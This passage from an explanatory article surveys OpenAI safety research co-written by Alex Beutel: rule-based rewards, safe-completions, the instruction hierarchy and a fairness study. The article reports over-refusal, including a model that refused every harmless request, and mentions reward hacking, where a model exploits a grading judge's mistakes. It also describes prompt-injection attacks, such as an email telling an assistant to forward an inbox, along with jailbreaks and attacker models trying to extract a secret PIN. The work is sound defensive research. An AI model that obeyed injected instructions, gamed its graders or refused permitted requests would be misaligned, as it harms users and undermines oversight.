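(2026), Namuganga and Bindschaedler considered the advantage well established for data that rarely changes, but when they stress-tested five learned indexes designed for simultaneous updates, three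 lost keys or stopped making progress.

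## Safety-training and fairness experiments at OpenAI

Much of the research Beutel has co-written at OpenAI is about how to score a chatbot's answers to dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a crime, so that a model can learn from the scores. At Google, he and his colleagues could count clicks and viewing time, but those measures don't work here because the user may be pleased with a dangerous answer.

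### Rewards built from written rules

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that learns from human preferences how to score answers. Training for safety this way requires many human ratings, and raters may favor answers for reasons nobody intended. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

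Mu, Helyar and colleagues replaced most of these ratings with written rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Tong Mu and Alec Helyar led the work, and Beutel is eighth of the ten authors. In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI dates its use of the method to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Beutel joined three months later, so OpenAI was already using some form of the method when he arrived.

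The method has five steps:

1. Write a policy that gives the right type of response to each kind of request. The team's test policy had three types: a brief "hard" refusal, a more sympathetic "soft" refusal for people at risk of self-harm, and compliance.
2. Break the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental".
3. Have a language model, the grader, estimate the probability that each proposition is true of an answer.
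4. Write rules that rank answers by their propositions. For a hard refusal, a short apology without judgment is ideal, a judgmental refusal is worse and compliance is unacceptable.
5. Find weights for the propositions that make the rewards match these rankings.

The total reward for an answer *c* to a request *p* is

R(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

Here R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, φᵢ is usually the grader's probability for proposition *i*, and wᵢ is its weight. The team had trained its main reward model only for helpfulness, so its scores couldn't distinguish good refusals from bad ones.

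In an invented example, this reward model scores a refusal that scolds the user slightly higher than a plain one, the apology has a weight of +0.5, and judgmental language has a weight of −1.

| Answer | Reward model | Probability of apology | Probability of judgment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental refusal | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.4 |
| Plain refusal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.1 |

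The rules reverse the ranking, so training now favors the plain refusal. It leads by 0.7, but because the team's fitting procedure aims for a lead of at least 1, the procedure would adjust the weights further.

To fit the weights, the team had a language model write four answers to each request: one ideal, two flawed and one with disallowed content. Each response type had only about 20 weights, so fitting them took a few minutes on a laptop. The team needed human labels for just 518 answers, which it used to improve the grader's instructions.

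Mu and colleagues compared three large models: one trained only for helpfulness, one trained with human safety ratings, and one trained with the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
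| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so refusing a harmless request counts against a model as much as giving unsafe content. The model trained with rules scored highest, and the model with no safety training beat the one trained on human ratings. Someone more worried about dangerous answers could reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings. It also did best on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chats. By the team's automated measure, 99.8% of its answers there were safe, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rules and 69.3% for the one trained only for helpfulness.

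The first version of the human-rated model refused every harmless request in the test because its training data had too few examples of refusals rated as bad answers. The team added such examples by hand and retrained the model. A better set of ratings might have narrowed the gap further, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this dataset than against human feedback in general.

Rule-based rewards avoid that problem because the grader penalizes a wrong refusal directly. But they need a good grader, and accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. Mu and colleagues wrote that the method suits behavior that people can describe in clear rules and would be harder to apply to something like essay quality. Moving judgments from people to a language model reduces human supervision and can magnify the model's biases, so they suggested combining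 the rules with human data.

### Reasoning about policies and answering in part

Rule-based rewards train the chatbot on scores without giving it the policy behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), led by Melody Guan with Beutel as fourteenth of fifteen authors, presents a method that teaches models the text of the safety policies and trains them to reason about it before answering. OpenAI used the method for its o-series reasoning models, although *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some remaining unsafe behavior to the base model.

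These models still mostly chose between complying and refusing, which works badly for "dual-use" requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

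Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. Yuan Yuan is the first author and Beutel the fifth of seven. The method keeps the policy reasoning of deliberative alignment but changes the reward to

r = h × s

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, meaning that the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer alternative.

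Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores stops helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. In an invented example, full instructions for something dangerous might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation with safe alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the scores were added, the dangerous answer would get 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

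OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal behavior to focus on whether an answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing. A model may therefore describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but not give usable instructions. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

The team tested the method in two comparisons, using about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. One compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also differed from o3 in its data, design and general ability.

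GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. The comparison between the two experimental models is better evidence about the training method, and its results were more modest. Safety improved on dual-use requests and stayed about the same overall on benign and malicious ones, but fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal behavior.

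On 620 requests related to biological risks, GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3. An automated grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of its unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two experimental models were equally safe on these requests, and the new training only made answers more helpful. Other changes may therefore explain most of why GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3.

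In the experimental pair, helpfulness on malicious requests improved the most, rising by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of the gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety information 2 and a useful alternative 3. A model that learns to offer alternatives will therefore score higher whether or not users want them.

Outside reviewers, who used their own judgment and didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 requests about illegal behavior from the same pool. For the experimental pair, they found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal-trained answers safe. This supports the claim that the method makes answers more useful without making them less safe, at least on ordinary requests from ChatGPT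 users.

Other researchers have separated answering from refusing more strictly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model to explain it and offer something constructive.

### Which instructions to follow

A safety policy is of little use if a user can get the model to ignore it. Chatbots receive instructions from several sources, including the company that runs the service, the user, and any web pages or emails the model reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model processes. For example, an email might contain a command for an email assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

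*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed ranking these sources. System messages, which set up the service, come first, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools such as web search. Eric Wallace, Kai Xiao and Reimar Leike contributed equally as lead authors, and Beutel is listed last of the six authors.

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, the team split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put them at different priority levels and trained the model to follow them all. For conflicting instructions, the team trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranked one weren't there, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed.

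Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63% on the main tests. It also improved by more than 30% on jailbreaks, attempts to make a model ignore its safety training, even though the team had left them out of the training data. However, the models more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks and planned to train against attackers more directly. Beutel also worked on automating red teaming in 2024.

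IH-Challenge, the March 2026 dataset, follows up on that plan. Its lead authors, Chuan Guo, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe and Sicheng Zhu, contributed equally, and Beutel is twelfth of thirteen authors. Xiao, the last author, also worked on the 2024 paper. The hierarchy now has a developer level between system and user.

The 2024 project often used GPT-4 to judge whether a model had handled conflicting instructions correctly. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. Guo and colleagues avoided this by building conflicts that a short program can grade. For example, a system message might include an instruction never to reveal the PIN 2878, and the program checks whether those digits appear in the answer. The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict, so a model that fails has usually followed the wrong instruction.

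During training, a second model acts as the attacker. It writes a lower-ranked message, tests it on the current version of the chatbot and revises it based on the result. The attacker can't change the higher-ranked instruction, so the grading program stays valid whatever the attacker writes.

A model could pass many of these tests by refusing any request that mentions a password. The team therefore included harmless tasks that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message says is not confidential. Without these tasks, the model became slightly more resistant to attacks, but its average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

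The team trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, with these results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behavior, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
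| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The fall in unsafe behavior is the most interesting result because the dataset contains no tasks about dangerous requests, which a simple program can't grade reliably. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give more weight to the system message, including any safety policy in it. This would also explain why the benefit depends on a good policy.

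The 127 paid human attackers could keep refining their attacks, and those who succeeded usually shared a $510 bounty. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, up from 33 before training. Adding a second copy of the model to check its answers cut their success rate further, to 7.1%. They attacked only the simple tasks in IH-Challenge, so the experiment didn't test an agent working through a long job with access to someone's email.

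The perfect score on prompt injection came from a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't measure how well the model resists an attacker who adapts to it. When the team trained an automated attacker against the finished model on IH-Challenge tasks, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising.

All the tests use text, and *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) points out that such work leaves out conflicting instructions in images. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found no published training method that has more than three or four levels or penalizes serious violations more than minor ones. The benchmarks also treat the higher-ranked instruction as the right one to follow, and don't test what a model should do if the company running it gives a harmful order.

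### Fairness to the person asking

Research on fairness in machine learning has mostly dealt with decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) studied fairness to the person using the chatbot, who is more likely to be writing a résumé than screening one. Tyna Eloundou led the work, and Beutel is second of the ten authors. The team presented it at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

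ChatGPT can remember a user's name, which may suggest the person's gender or race. The team took real requests and generated answers to each one, changing only the user's name. In one example, a user asked for simple projects for "ECE", and an older model suggested early childhood education projects when the name was typically female and electrical and computer engineering projects when it was typically male.

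A single pair like this proves little because a chatbot can give two different answers even to the same person. The team therefore looked for patterns across millions of chats, covering 66 kinds of task and six OpenAI models. A second language model compared the answers and judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The researchers received only the overall patterns from it, so they could study real use without reading people's private chats.

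To check these judgments, the team had people and the language model rate the same public chats. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the model's ratings matched people's more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial and ethnic ones. The results for gender are therefore more reliable.

The study found no difference in the overall quality of answers between groups. Harmful stereotypes appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases on average. The rate was highest for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and for open-ended tasks such as writing a story. Some differences were subtler. Stories tended to have a main character of the gender suggested by the user's name, and people with typically female names got friendlier, simpler language slightly more often.

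An average this low can hide problems in particular tasks, and ChatGPT is so widely used that even a rare failure affects many people. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, ten million answers would include 10,000 with a harmful stereotype. The rate also depends on what the second model classifies as harmful. That model was also from OpenAI, so it may miss some of the same stereotypes as the models it evaluated.

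Names are also a rough signal of race and gender, because many people's names suggest little about their race and a name can suggest the wrong gender. The study covered two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, using names common in the United States and mostly English-language chats. A person's dialect, interests and earlier messages can also give a chatbot clues about who they are. The study changed only the name, so it can't show whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of those other clues.
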